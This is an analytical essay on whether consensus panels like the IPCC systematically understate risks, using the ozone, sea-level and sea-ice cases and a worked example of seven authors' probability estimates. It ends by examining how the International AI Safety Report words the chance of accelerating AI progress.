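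The scientists announced their preliminary results on 3 February, before the expedition had finished. In *UARS shows high ozone depletion over populated area*, a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the scientist in charge of a satellite instrument said that chlorine monoxide could cause significant ozone destruction, "perhaps even" an Arctic ozone hole, if its levels were sustained. An environmental newsletter, RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, reported NASA as saying that ozone losses of up to 30% might occur over Toronto and Boston.

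Politicians reacted fast. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for an earlier end to CFCs, and President Bush moved the deadline for a complete ban from 2000 to the end of 1995, as Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) recounts.

No Arctic hole appeared that spring. The stratosphere had warmed in late January, so the danger was probably already shrinking when NASA announced it. Temperatures were low enough for the clouds over a span of only 39 days that winter, compared with 68 in an average winter. The expedition still found that about 20% of the ozone at altitudes of 16 to 17 km was gone. Its scientists warned in April that a colder winter would very likely bring larger losses.

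Critics attacked NASA anyway. The Washington Times accused it of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and Reason suggested that it had timed the announcement to help its budget request. A NASA scientist told Reason that the agency "really jumped the gun", and a government meteorologist implied that this was "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman then promised no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell".

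Opponents of the CFC ban were still using the episode in 1995. The American Institute of Physics reports that the physicist Fred Singer testified at a congressional hearing that the faster phase-out rested on nothing more than a "widely criticized NASA press conference". Congress was considering a bill to delay the ban until 2000, but the bill did not become law, according to *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright 2005), a history published by the agency.

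Later Arctic ozone losses showed that NASA had the chemistry right. The World Meteorological Organization's *Arctic ozone depletion reached record level* (2020) reports that the Arctic lost nearly 50% of its ozone in the spring of 2011. *Near-Complete Local Reduction of Arctic Stratospheric Ozone by Severe Chemical Loss* (Wohltmann et al.) found that the loss in 2020 peaked at 93%, at an altitude of 18 km in the worst-affected air. But NASA may have overstated how close the danger was in 1992. The following winter stayed cold through February, yet NASA's scientists saw no obvious Arctic hole, according to JPL's *Ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last* (1993).

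The NASA scientists did not err on the side of least drama in February 1992. The case matters to the hypothesis because they and others may have learned from the reaction. Many ozone researchers later worked on IPCC reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of them, told Brysse that each IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought one reason was the industry's treatment of Ben Santer, who he said was "absolutely vilified". Santer was the lead author of the chapter in the 1995 report that attributed global warming to human activity. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report.

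These are two people's impressions, and Shanklin's does not fit the hypothesis well. A scientist who expects one outcome but publishes a milder one to protect the panel's credibility is making a deliberate choice, which is different from an unnoticed effect of professional norms. Brysse and colleagues think the two work together. They argue that scientists often resist outside pressure, but find this harder when it pushes them in the direction their instincts already lean.

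### West Antarctic ice in the 2007 report

Panels can also understate a risk by leaving out whatever they can't model. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about 5 metres. In 2001 the IPCC's Third Assessment Report judged the sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain figure for how fast it might shrink after that.

Then researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating platform of ice on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks. The glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the sea because the shelf no longer held them back. The models could not reproduce the rapid collapse or this loss of support. Some experts still thought the changes were temporary.

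According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC authors writing the sea-level projections for the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 had at least four options:

1. They could use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their flaws.
2. They could make rough estimates by several simpler methods, publish all of them and discuss how credible each was.
3. They could add up the contributions they could calculate and call the total a probable minimum.
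4. They could add up the same contributions and assume that ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The projection included only the contributions that could be calculated, which were the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets. The report labelled it a model-based range that excluded rapid future changes in ice flow. Its summary warned that such changes could raise sea levels further and that there was no consensus on how much.

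Any total has to include some value for an unknown contribution. Holding ice flow at its recent rate gave the same total as predicting that it would never speed up, although the report made no such prediction. The range was therefore narrower than in 2001 and had a lower upper limit, even though researchers had just discovered that they understood the ice less well than they had thought. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of sea-level rise as high as two metres.

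*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws policymakers' attention to the number for the expected outcome and away from extreme possibilities. In a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008), several IPCC authors called this account misleading and pointed out that the summary discussed the missing ice flow in words. *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) replied that a number in a prominent table attracts attention and that readers often ignore the words that qualify it. It noted that people frequently cited the 59 cm maximum without any caveat.

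The case is weaker evidence for a bias against drama than it first appears. Several IPCC authors told interviewers they had made the best judgement they could at the time. The literature on rough estimates was still emerging and had not passed peer review. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, traced the decision through interviews and IPCC documents and found that new data and the way the IPCC formed its writing teams both contributed. They reported that their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

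But peer review and missing data don't explain why this team decided against rough estimates when other IPCC teams published them. The climate sensitivity team gave a wide range of values with probabilities, and the climate impacts group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea levels, so the IPCC's rules allowed such estimates.

Nearly all ozone models before 1985 also left out the reactions on cloud particles, which most researchers had discounted. When Brysse and colleagues wrote, no IPCC projection included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. These omissions all made the forecasts milder, but a missing process could also make a forecast too alarming. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to check whether panels leave out reassuring processes as readily as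 alarming ones when both are equally hard to model.

### Anchoring on the last report

People who start from a number tend to adjust it too little when new evidence arrives, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Assessment panels usually start from the previous report. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that their estimates can stay closer to earlier values than the evidence justifies.

Suppose the last report put a risk at 10% and new evidence points to 30%. A panel that anchors on the old figure and moves only halfway will publish 20%, which is too low. If the new evidence points to 2%, the same panel will publish 6%, which is too high. Anchoring therefore understates a risk only when new evidence points to a higher risk than the last report did. Brysse and colleagues accept that anchoring can't explain errors that are mostly in one direction.

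A consensus process can make authors neglect an extreme result. In 2005, researchers who ran a simplified climate model many times found a nearly 5% probability that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 8 °C, compared with the usual estimate of about 3 °C. The IPCC's 2007 report did little to explore what such a high value would mean.

### A sentence that seven authors can sign

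Consensus panels also need wording that every author accepts. Suppose seven authors estimate the probability that an ice shelf protecting a port will collapse within 30 years. Their estimates are 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40%, with a median of 10% and a mean of about 15%. Each author will sign a statement only if it is consistent with their own estimate.

| Wording | Meaning | Authors who can sign |
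|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 4 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 6 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 1 |
| At least 2% | 2–100% | 7 |
| Cannot be ruled out | above 0% | 7 |

No term on the IPCC's likelihood scale is acceptable to all seven authors. "Unlikely" comes closest, but the author who puts the chance at 40% rejects it. The panel could persuade that author to accept "unlikely", which would hide that two of the seven put the chance at 30% or more. It could report only that agreement is low. Or it could write that a collapse "cannot be ruled out", which nobody will dispute because it is true of almost anything.

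The port's risk manager can pay $50 million for a sea wall that would prevent $1 billion of damage if the shelf collapsed, so the wall is worth building if the probability of collapse is above 5%. If the manager reads "at least 2%" and plans for 2%, the expected damage is $20 million and the port doesn't build the wall. At the authors' mean probability, the expected damage is about $153 million, about three times the cost of the wall. Four authors gave probabilities above 5%, two gave exactly 5%, and one gave a lower probability. The manager would have learned more from any of the four higher estimates than from the statement all the authors signed.

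The mean is the better average here if the manager trusts the authors equally, because expected damage depends on it. The median does not depend on how worried the most worried authors are. If the author at 40% had said 90%, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would rise to 22%.

Unanimity understates a risk mainly when a panel treats safety as the default and holds alarming claims to a higher standard of proof, so that it ends up with the low figure. The need for agreement alone would also let all seven authors sign "at most 40%", which would make the risk look larger than most of them believe, or "between 2% and 40%", if they were willing to publish such a wide range.

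### Approval by governments

At the IPCC, once the authors have agreed on a summary, governments must approve it sentence by sentence. A delegation can object that a word is imprecise, ask for a number the authors don't have, and propose deleting the sentence if they can't supply one. The authors can defend the wording, but the meeting has many more sentences to approve in limited time.

According to *Uncertainty*, the Saudi delegation used this approach persistently in 2021. In one paragraph, the delegation preferred "main" to "dominant", partly because "dominant" was not in the IPCC's calibrated language. The likelihood scale was meant to make findings clearer, but it also gives opponents a reason to object to any strong word that isn't on it.

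The effect of government approval on the wording is uncertain. Sometimes the original text survived after the authors explained their reasons, and the German delegation pushed for stronger statements. The approval meeting also can't explain the 2007 sea-level range, because the authors had already left out changes in ice flow when they made the projections.

### False alarms and misses

A panel deciding whether to issue a warning can make two mistakes. It can warn of something that doesn't happen (a false alarm, or Type 1 error) or fail to warn of something that does (a miss, or Type 2 error). With the same evidence, it can make one mistake less likely only by making the other more likely.

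If *p* is the probability of the event, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, the expected loss is *p* × *M* when the panel stays silent and (1 − *p*) × *F* when it warns. The panel should warn when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. A panel that warned only when it was 95% sure would be acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as harmful as a miss.

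Suppose a panel faces 100 separate threats, each with a 10% chance of happening. It will raise about 90 false alarms if it warns of them all and miss about 10 disasters if it warns of none. If a missed disaster does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, staying silent does more than twice as much harm as warning, so the panel should warn every time, even though about nine in ten warnings will look mistaken.

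Brysse and colleagues point out that scientists usually guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed effects. By convention, they require a confidence level of 95% or higher before they accept an effect as real. This keeps errors out of the scientific record, but it can do a lot of harm when delay is dangerous. The precautionary principle, which the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration adopted, holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage.

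But false alarms do harm that is easy to leave out of *F*. Shanklin told Brysse that if scientists cry wolf too often, nobody will believe them when the danger is real. The attacks on NASA give this some support, although Congress kept the CFC ban. A panel therefore has reason to be careful with warnings, but Brysse and colleagues ask what credibility is for if the panel never uses it to alert people to a real hazard.

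A panel can avoid much of this problem by publishing its probability and letting governments set their own thresholds. A port, an insurer and a nuclear regulator face different consequences and may reasonably respond to the same 10% in different ways. The panel still has to decide which risks to mention. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that they can frame a finding to minimise either false positives or false negatives, and that this choice changes the information it emphasises.

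### Keeping disagreement visible

The easiest remedy is for each author to write down a probability before the group talks. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. If the most senior of the seven authors opens the meeting with "about 5%", the author whose estimate is 40% may say 20%, and the group won't find out how much it disagreed. Written estimates preserve the original spread, so if people later change their minds, the group can check whether they heard a good argument or just gave in.

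Formal expert elicitation is more thorough. A team defines the event precisely, chooses specialists, asks each of them for probabilities and reasons, and publishes the results. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have used it for the long-term future of the West Antarctic ice, where the models had failed. But elicitation doesn't create new evidence. The results depend on which specialists the team chooses, and the specialists may share a mistake. According to Mastrandrea and colleagues, experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works. The West Antarctic ice presented that kind of uncertainty.

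Panels could also publish their disagreements. IPCC procedures already allow formal minority reports on a summary, but authors and governments rarely use them, according to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022). Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested short special reports on particular dangers, perhaps written by competing teams of experts, with full consensus assessments no more than once a decade. If two teams estimated sea level rise at 50 cm and 150 cm, a government would at least know that it couldn't rely on either figure.

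The argument against publishing dissent is that consensus gives a panel its authority. Many people expect scientists with the same evidence to reach the same conclusion, so opponents could use a published dissent to dismiss the whole assessment. Hulme describes the opposing view, that officially recognised minority opinions can increase trust because they show the process was fair. He also compares panels with courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry authority without unanimous votes. Neither side has much direct evidence about how governments would react.

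The seven authors could agree on a candid statement, such as "Our estimates of the probability range from 2% to 40%, with a median of 10% and a mean of 15%. Three of the seven authors put it at 15% or higher." All seven could sign this, including the author whose estimate is 2%, because it describes the panel's views without requiring anyone to accept another author's number.

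## Whether the IPCC's record shows understatement

The IPCC has published projections since 1990, so researchers can check whether its early figures were too mild. Brysse and colleagues reviewed several such checks before they proposed that scientists err on the side of least drama. They thought the 1990 report had overestimated, but in the three later reports they saw either no bias or a tendency to underestimate. How strongly this supports their hypothesis depends on which comparisons people chose and how they made them.

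### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of a projection has to include its range. RealClimate's *Model data comparison lesson 2* (2008), a post on a blog by climate scientists, gives an example from physics. If a theory predicts that falling objects accelerate at 9.84 m/s², give or take 0.05, a measurement of 9.81 supports it. If the margin is only 0.01, the same measurement contradicts it. The comparison also needs enough years for the trend to stand out from natural swings. RealClimate's writers thought eight years were too few and 17 were enough.

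Climate projections also depend on assumed emissions. If people emit less than a scenario assumes, the planet will warm less than projected even if the climate model is perfect. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, allowed for this by dividing warming by forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other factors make to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

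implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projects 0.6 °C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.2 W/m², but forcing rises by only 0.8 W/m² and the planet warms by 0.4 °C. The projected warming was 50% too high. But the projection and the outcome both imply 1.85 °C of warming per doubling of CO2, so the error came from the emissions assumptions. A government that planned for 0.6 °C was still misinformed, so both the warming and the implied response are worth comparing.

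The third requirement is a rule for choosing cases that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Brysse and colleagues used whatever reviews already existed, including one written to summarise what scientists had learned since the last IPCC report. Such a review will naturally focus on surprises. Hausfather and colleagues instead searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and forcing. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added one from each of the first three IPCC reports.

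### Temperature

The projections in the IPCC's 2001 report start in 1990. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) found that the world warmed by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, which is in the upper part of the projected range. The paper lists natural variability first among the possible reasons, followed by weaker cooling from airborne particles and a climate more sensitive than the models assumed.

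Four more years of data supported the first explanation. *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, shows the trend near the centre of the range once the cooler years after 2006 are included.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compared all four IPCC reports with observations in a 2008 letter. He concluded that temperatures were at the low end of the 1990 report's range and the high end of the 2001 report's. RealClimate objected that he had drawn a single line for each report, leaving out the ranges, and that the 1990 scenario covered only greenhouse gases, while the real climate also responded to cooling particles. Pielke replied that adding the ranges wouldn't change his conclusion. His 2013 update, *Global temperature trends and IPCC*, found that warming from 1990 to 2012 had run at 47% of the rate projected in 1990,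 91% of the 1995 rate and 80% of the 2001 rate.

The verdict on the 2001 report therefore changed within a few years:

| Data up to | Checked by | Warming compared with the 2001 projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rahmstorf and colleagues | 0.22 °C per decade, in the upper part of the range |
| 2010 | PIK | 0.17–0.19 °C per decade, near the centre (0.15–0.20) |
| 2012 | Pielke | 80% of a single projected line |
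| 2017 | Hausfather and colleagues | Consistent with the projection |

Someone could have cited temperature as a case of understatement using data through 2006, or as a case of exaggeration using data through 2012. Sixteen or even 22 years is rather short for this kind of test.

Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero. Of the 17 projections they evaluated, 10 were consistent on temperature alone, four projected too much warming and three too little. When they accounted for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 were consistent. They found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

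Forcing also explains much of the error in the projections that critics cite most often. In the 1990 IPCC projection, forcing grew 55% faster than it did in reality. The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 model, which he presented to Congress, overestimated warming by about 54% and the growth in forcing by 27%. Correcting for forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the warming overestimate to roughly 21%, small enough to count as consistent with observations. Hansen's scenario overestimated methane and halocarbons, the group of gases that includes CFCs. Part of that error may have arisen because governments later phased out CFCs in response to warnings about the ozone layer.

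The Hausfather test is the best of these, but it is lenient. A projection with a wide margin of error passes easily, and the margins for the 2001 report are very wide because its test period is only 16 years. Fourteen of the 17 projections came from individual papers, so the study tests climate models more than consensus panels. The IPCC reproduced the comparison in its Sixth Assessment Report, in the figure *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

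*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026), which summarises an annual update by Piers Forster and colleagues, reports that human activities had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025 and would push warming past 1.5 °C in about four years. This implies a pace of about 0.3 °C per decade, well above the 0.15–0.20 °C that the 2001 report projected for the two decades after 1990. But those projections were for an earlier period, so the faster pace doesn't show that they were too low. A fair test would compare warming in the 2020s with a newer report's projection for that decade and allow for the actual forcing.

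### Sea level

The evidence for understatement is stronger for sea level. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the 2001 report's best estimate was below 2 mm. Rahmstorf and colleagues noted that sea level was following the upper limit of the report's projections, which included extra uncertainty about land ice. They cautioned that natural variability over so short a period could explain much of the gap.

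The gap in sea-level rise lasted, unlike the temperature gap. With data to 2010, PIK still found a rise of 3.3 mm a year, against the IPCC's best estimate of 1.9 mm. A 2012 paper by Rahmstorf and two colleagues, quoted in *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013), put the rise for 1993–2011 at 3.2 mm a year, 60% faster than the projected 2.0 mm.

Emissions can't easily explain the difference. Carbon dioxide had followed the 2001 projections almost exactly, partly because errors about emissions and about natural absorption cancelled out. Temperature was also within its projected range. The shortfall therefore came mostly from the estimate of how the sea would respond.

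Rahmstorf and colleagues found that most of the rapid sea-level rise up to 2006 came from the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions, and that the ice sheets' contribution was still small. dana1981 instead blames the ice sheets, an explanation suggested by the ice flow missing from the 2007 report (see the previous section). The *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review by an international group of climate scientists, reported that the upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations suggested. An error about ocean heat is a less obvious case of scientists avoiding drama than an error about collapsing ice.

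Other IPCC reports did better or erred in the opposite direction. Pielke found that the 1990 report's best estimate of sea level rise was too high. Törnqvist and a colleague at Tulane University compared the Second Assessment Report, from the mid-1990s, with three decades of satellite data. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* calls the report's projections remarkably accurate. The report's most likely value was a rise of 8 cm, and the sea rose 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. The report's largest known error was underestimating the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm. Since its total was only 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm, so the total was close partly by luck.

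Later work on regional sea levels is more favourable to the projections. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, filtered out natural variability and found that projections agreed with observations over 96% of the ocean's area, within a 90% confidence interval. The projections tended to overestimate the change caused by water added to the ocean, for example from melting ice. These findings don't contradict the global results, because regional errors can cancel out or add up in a global average.

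The Forster update puts the average sea level rise at 3.40 mm a year since 1993 and 3.84 mm since 2018. The second figure is uncertain (3.01 to 4.67 mm) because it covers so few years. A constant gap of 1.3 mm a year between projection and outcome would amount to 13 cm over a century, but the greater concern is that ice loss could speed up. The Sixth Assessment Report no longer confines this possibility to a caveat. Its sea level graph shows likely ranges for two emissions scenarios, plus a dashed curve for improbable but damaging ice-sheet processes under very high emissions. The IPCC has low confidence in projections of these processes, but including them in the graph addresses much of the criticism of the 2007 report.

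### Sea ice, storms and emissions

Arctic summer sea ice is another case where the IPCC's figures were too mild. The ice shrank to a record low in 2007, and the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* found that it had retreated much faster than in any model used for that year's IPCC report. The summer minimum was larger in the next few years, then fell to a new record low in 2012. Brysse and colleagues' evidence ends there, so it doesn't show whether the models remained too slow after 2012. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis* also found that rainfall had intensified faster than predicted in already wet regions.

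The IPCC made an alarming claim about hurricanes and later weakened it, which doesn't fit the pattern of understatement. Its 2007 report said that people had "more likely than not" contributed to an increase in intense tropical storms since 1970. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of views concluded that it was uncertain whether storm activity had changed more than natural variability would explain. A later IPCC special report assigned only low confidence to a human contribution. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's view was somewhat more forceful than the experts', though they consider the difference small.

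The US National Research Council concluded in 2009 that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" about emissions, surface temperature and sea level. For emissions, it cited China, where the IPCC had assumed growth of about 3 to 4% a year and a province-by-province inventory found 10 to 11%. This large error was a misjudgement of China's economy, and climate scientists' reluctance to sound alarming is an unlikely cause. Most of the older models that Hausfather and colleagues examined erred in the other direction, assuming that carbon dioxide would rise faster than it did.

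The council's review, the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* and the Rahmstorf paper all cite the same few years of sea level and temperature data, so they are not fully independent confirmations of the same finding. Brysse and colleagues describe the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* as an independent analysis, but they acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with the Rahmstorf data. A second team that gets the same answer from the same measurements mainly confirms the first team's calculations.

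### Cautious words and low projections

A panel can also understate its certainty. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) argues that the IPCC does so. It counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report and found that the average confidence level was medium. Barely 8% of the findings evaluated used terms for the highest certainty, according to the University of Adelaide press release *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change*. In it, Bradshaw says that the real certainty is much higher than the IPCC implies and that "the threats are much worse".

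The count alone can't show that projections were low or that their wording was too cautious. A projection is low if the outcome exceeds it, and wording is too cautious if the evidence justified a stronger term. A panel could state an alarming figure cautiously, as in "the sea will rise 2 metres (low confidence)", or a mild one confidently, as in "the sea will rise at least 10 cm (very high confidence)". To show that "medium confidence" was too cautious, someone would have to check the evidence behind each finding or see how often such findings turned out to be true.

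A count of terms also misses the most certain findings, because the IPCC may state those as plain fact. Suppose a volume has 125 findings, 25 stated as plain fact and 100 with a term. If 8 of the 100 have the strongest term, the count gives 8%. But the authors were almost certain of those 8 and the 25 plain facts, which is 33 of the 125 findings, or 26%.

Average confidence may also be low because of the subject. A report that covers many new and unsettled questions will have lower average confidence than one that repeats textbook physics, but it may be more useful to governments.

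The University of Waterloo's *Language about climate change differs between proponents and skeptics* describes a separate study that compared the language of an IPCC report with that of a rival report by the NIPCC, a group of climate sceptics. The IPCC's style was less assertive. One of the researchers, Medimorec, suggested that political pressure may have made climate scientists careful with words. The study is good evidence that the IPCC's style was cautious, but it doesn't show that the IPCC was less assertive than its evidence allowed, because the rival report was written to dispute the consensus.

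### Is the bias against drama or against guesswork?

Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller and one of Hausfather's co-authors, accepts in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) that the IPCC has made mistakes but doubts that an aversion to drama caused them. He calls the ice-sheet and ozone cases "weak tea" as evidence for such a bias, and argues that they show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning and the need for better caveats.

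He also points out that scientists do make dramatic predictions, some of them bad. In 2008 some predicted imminent global cooling, and in the 2010s a few researchers predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. Schmidt criticised the sea-ice predictions because they had no physical basis. Someone who saw only that he was arguing for a milder forecast might have mistaken his criticism for reticence. In 2005 he and his colleagues had made a dramatic prediction of their own, about Arctic ozone, and it proved skilful.

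Stefan Rahmstorf replied in the comments that scientists who make dramatic predictions are exceptions. He suspected that people who have always lived in a stable world have a subconscious bias towards believing in one. A scientist who departs from the moderate mainstream also risks ridicule and public attacks, and consensus writing tends towards what many authors can accept. Another commenter, Urs Neu, agreed that there may be a bias and gave another reason for it. If scientists discuss only what they can calculate, he argued, they may leave out the developments that matter most in a worst case, as the IPCC did with unstable ice sheets.

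People disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Schmidt has a good objection to the claim that scientists shy away from alarming results. But a port manager deciding how high to build a wall is no better off if the missing ice was left out because there was no model for it. The cause does affect the remedy. If the problem is modelling limits, a panel can ask experts for rough estimates of what the models omit, but if authors are afraid of sounding alarmist, their rough estimates may be too low as well.

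Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that reticence affects the substance of science as well as its style. They cite the projections reviewed by Brysse and colleagues. They also cite scientists' adoption of the terms "pause" and "hiatus" for a halt in warming that they say the evidence didn't support. They think scientists should aim to be accurate, neither conservative nor adventurous, but that standard doesn't settle whether the IPCC has fallen short of it. Their evidence isn't independent, since Oreskes co-wrote the Brysse paper. Lewandowsky later co-wrote the count of IPCC terms.

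### Critics who see overstatement

Other writers think public claims about climate change go too far, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk gives several examples. In 2018, the Guardian warned in a headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, but the IPCC had identified 2030 as the approximate deadline for limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Researchers have often described a very high emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although it assumes that coal use per person will grow sixfold by 2100. One study estimated that climate change had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely but only about one degree hotter.

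The heat wave figures are compatible, because a small shift in average temperature can greatly change the odds of extreme heat. But a journalist who reports only the first figure will make the change sound larger.

Most of these examples concern newspapers, campaigners and individual studies. The essay treats the IPCC as the more careful source, and cites its finding that global trends in hurricanes, droughts and floods show no major shift. The criticism of RCP8.5 applies more directly to the IPCC, whose reports use it. Hausfather and colleagues describe RCP8.5 as an extreme scenario meant to bracket plausible futures. If readers treat it as a forecast, they will expect too much warming, even if the IPCC's estimate of how the climate responds to emissions is right or slightly low.

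Public discussion can exaggerate a risk that an assessment understates, because newspapers and assessments have different authors and incentives. An exaggerated headline is therefore no evidence about a panel's projections.

### The record by variable

| Variable | Projections and outcomes | Evidence of understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | Mostly consistent; the 1990 projection was too high, largely because of forcing | Little or none |
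| Global sea level | 2001 best estimate far too low; mid-1990s estimate slightly low; 1990 estimate too high | Strong for 2001, weak as a general pattern |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Faster decline than in the 2007 report's models | Strong up to 2012 |
| Rainfall in wet regions | Intensified faster than predicted | Some, from one review |
| Intense hurricanes | IPCC claim slightly stronger than later expert judgements | None |
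| Carbon from thawing permafrost | Missing from IPCC projections when Brysse and colleagues wrote | Clear direction, unknown size |
| Emissions | Too high in 1990, too low for China in the 2000s | Mixed, and mostly about economics |

Sea level and sea ice are the best cases for understatement, but they can't establish a general tendency. If unbiased projections were equally likely to be too low or too high, four independent ones would all be too low one time in 16. But these variables aren't independent. A warmer ocean expands and also melts ice, so one error about ocean heat can make several projections too low at once. If the errors in four projections always moved together, all four would be too low half the time.

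Selective reporting can make an unbiased panel appear to understate change. If such a panel projected 20 variables, about ten would change faster than projected. A reviewer who wrote only about those ten, because they seemed more surprising, could report ten underestimates out of ten.

Outcomes are also weak evidence about how well a panel estimates extreme risks, which a consensus process is most likely to understate. Suppose a panel gives an ice-sheet collapse a 2% chance by some date when the evidence supports 20%, and no collapse happens. That outcome was 98% likely under the panel's figure and 80% likely under the correct one, so it favours the panel's figure by a factor of only about 1.2. Detecting the error would take many such forecasts.

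A quicker test would compare the estimates that authors write down privately with those their panel publishes, since this would not require waiting decades for outcomes. If the published estimates were consistently milder across subjects, that would be direct evidence that the process weakens findings.

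## How AI assessments word the chance of acceleration

The second *International AI Safety Report* allows a rough version of this test because it contains both a vague phrase and some numbers. The report calls a dramatic acceleration of AI progress "plausible" in its executive summary. About 25 pages later, in section 1.3 (on AI capabilities by 2030), it gives numbers from a pilot study of forecasters.

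### Four scenarios without probabilities

In the box of key information that opens Section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues wrote that plausible trajectories range from "incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration" and that there was "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They didn't define "plausible", "likely" or any other probability word in that section or in the pages that explain how they prepared the report.

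Bengio wanted this edition to help policymakers more than the first did. In his foreword, he wrote that the team had used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute "to present more specific scenarios and forecasts". The team also publishes shorter updates between editions. The latest seems to be the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management, so section 1.3 is probably still the team's current statement on the pace of progress.

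The OECD's four scenarios describe what AI systems might be able to do in 2030, and each comes with one historical analogue.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer for a user but can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
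| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that finish many digital tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and revise their own strategic goals | DNA sequencing |

Bengio's team calls all four scenarios plausible and gives none of them a probability. This is reasonable if planners use the scenarios to check whether a plan would work in different futures, since a plan that works in all four doesn't need probabilities. But some preparations are useful in only one. Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on an emergency agency that would prevent $30 billion of harm if progress accelerated and would be useless otherwise. The agency is worth its cost if the chance of acceleration is above about 7%, and "plausible" could mean a chance higher or lower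 than that.

A reader who treats the listed outcomes as equally probable would put the chance of acceleration at one in three after reading the executive summary but one in four after reading section 1.3, only because the OECD splits the slow outcome into two there. The OECD also gives each scenario one analogue, which makes all four seem equally well precedented.

The dates are vague too, because "by 2030" can mean by the end of 2029 or by the end of 2030. According to the box, AI systems that keep improving at the current rate will be able to complete software tasks of "multiple days" by 2030. In the "Progress continues" scenario, they complete tasks of a month. Both could be right. If systems could do 30-minute tasks at the end of 2025 and the length doubled every seven months, it would reach about 58 hours, or seven working days, at the end of 2029 and about 190 hours, more than a working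 month, at the end of 2030.

### What the experts disagree about

There can be "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" even when experts agree on the chance of acceleration, so the phrase does not show how much is known about that chance. Suppose four experts each give acceleration a 15% chance and stalling a 10% chance. Two of them give continued progress 45% and slower progress 30%, and the other two reverse those figures. They disagree about which trajectory is most likely, but they could still give a minister a single figure for acceleration.

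The sentence would also be true if half the experts put the chance of acceleration at 60% and the other half at 2%, a disagreement the minister would want to know about.

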